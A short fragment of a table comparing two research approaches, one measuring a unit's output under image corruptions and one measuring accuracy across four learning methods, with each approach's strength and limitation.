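| Yang, Shi and colleagues | A unit's output, image corruptions | Covers large, ordinary changes | A constant unit counts as robust |
| Li and colleagues | Accuracy, across four ways of learning | Excludes shortcuts specific to one method | Depends on how the data set was extracted |
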